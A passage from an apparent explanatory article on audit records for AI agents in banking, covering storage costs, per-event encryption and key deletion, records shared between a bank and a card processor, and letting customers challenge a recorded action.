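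A saved copy of the reviewer's screen would be much larger. At half a megabyte per screen, 1,000 releases a day would need about 180 gigabytes a year, which is still cheap to store. Staff time is likely to be the main expense, because programmers have to build a read-back for each system and employees have to investigate the differences. The Flight Recorder's figures don't include that work, so they can't show that a complete record is affordable.

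Privacy is a harder problem because the record of the release puts the sale contract, the customer's account details and the reviewer's name in one place, where an attacker would find them all. The Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each event with a separate key and keeps only digests and basic details in the chain. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys, without access to the rest.

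This protection has limits. The recorder computes the keys for a batch from one batch key, so a court that obtains the batch key can read every event in that batch. The recorder also does not encrypt basic details, such as the time and the name of the tool. An entry such as "Lift block, 14:11" may reveal a good deal about a customer if someone can link it to an account.

Deleting data is also difficult in a log designed to prevent deletion. The recorder destroys an event's key and leaves the unreadable data in place. Anyone with the batch key can recompute the event's key, so Bindschaedler and colleagues call for destroying or replacing the batch key too. But the recorder computes batch keys from a master key, so someone could recreate a destroyed batch key as long as the master key exists. An organisation that expects deletion requests should create its batch keys independently. Bindschaedler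 and colleagues don't claim that erasing keys satisfies EU data protection law.

### Records split between organisations

The bank can log the instruction it sends to the card processor, but only the processor can log that it carried out the instruction. Erik P points out that banks solved a similar problem for cash machines. When a customer withdraws $200 from another bank's machine, several organisations each verify their own part before the machine dispenses the cash, and the banks settle later based on the shared record.

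The same could work for the card. The bank would send the identifier 4471-2, the processor would store it with its own entry, and a contract would require both companies to keep their records and exchange them on request. The Flight Recorder goes further by storing the digest of the request in the record of the agent that receives it. If they later disagree, a third party can compare both entries with the published digests without trusting either company.

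But a published digest proves only that an entry existed. Nobody can reconstruct the entry from the digest if the processor has lost it or refuses to hand it over. A small company has little power to negotiate such a contract with a large software provider, and some recipients, like the Philadelphia police with their tip form, have no contract with the sender.

### Letting the customer challenge the record

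The person with the strongest reason to check a record often can't see it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. They found that 37 clearly described how the system records actions, but only four clearly described independent checks on the result, two described recovery from mistakes, and one described a way to challenge an action. Research papers rarely describe complaints procedures, and companies may have some that they don't publish, so these numbers don't show how many agents lack one. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and similarly found few documented systems that reliably let people trace an action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

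Giving the customer the whole log would expose the reviewer's name and details of how the bank detects fraud. Shi and DiFranzo suggest showing different people different views of the same record. The bank's customer needs only the case number, what the bank approved and when, and the latest status of the account and the card. If the case system shows "released" but the customer's view shows "card: off", the customer can point to the failed instruction when they call, and the employee won't have to take their word for it.
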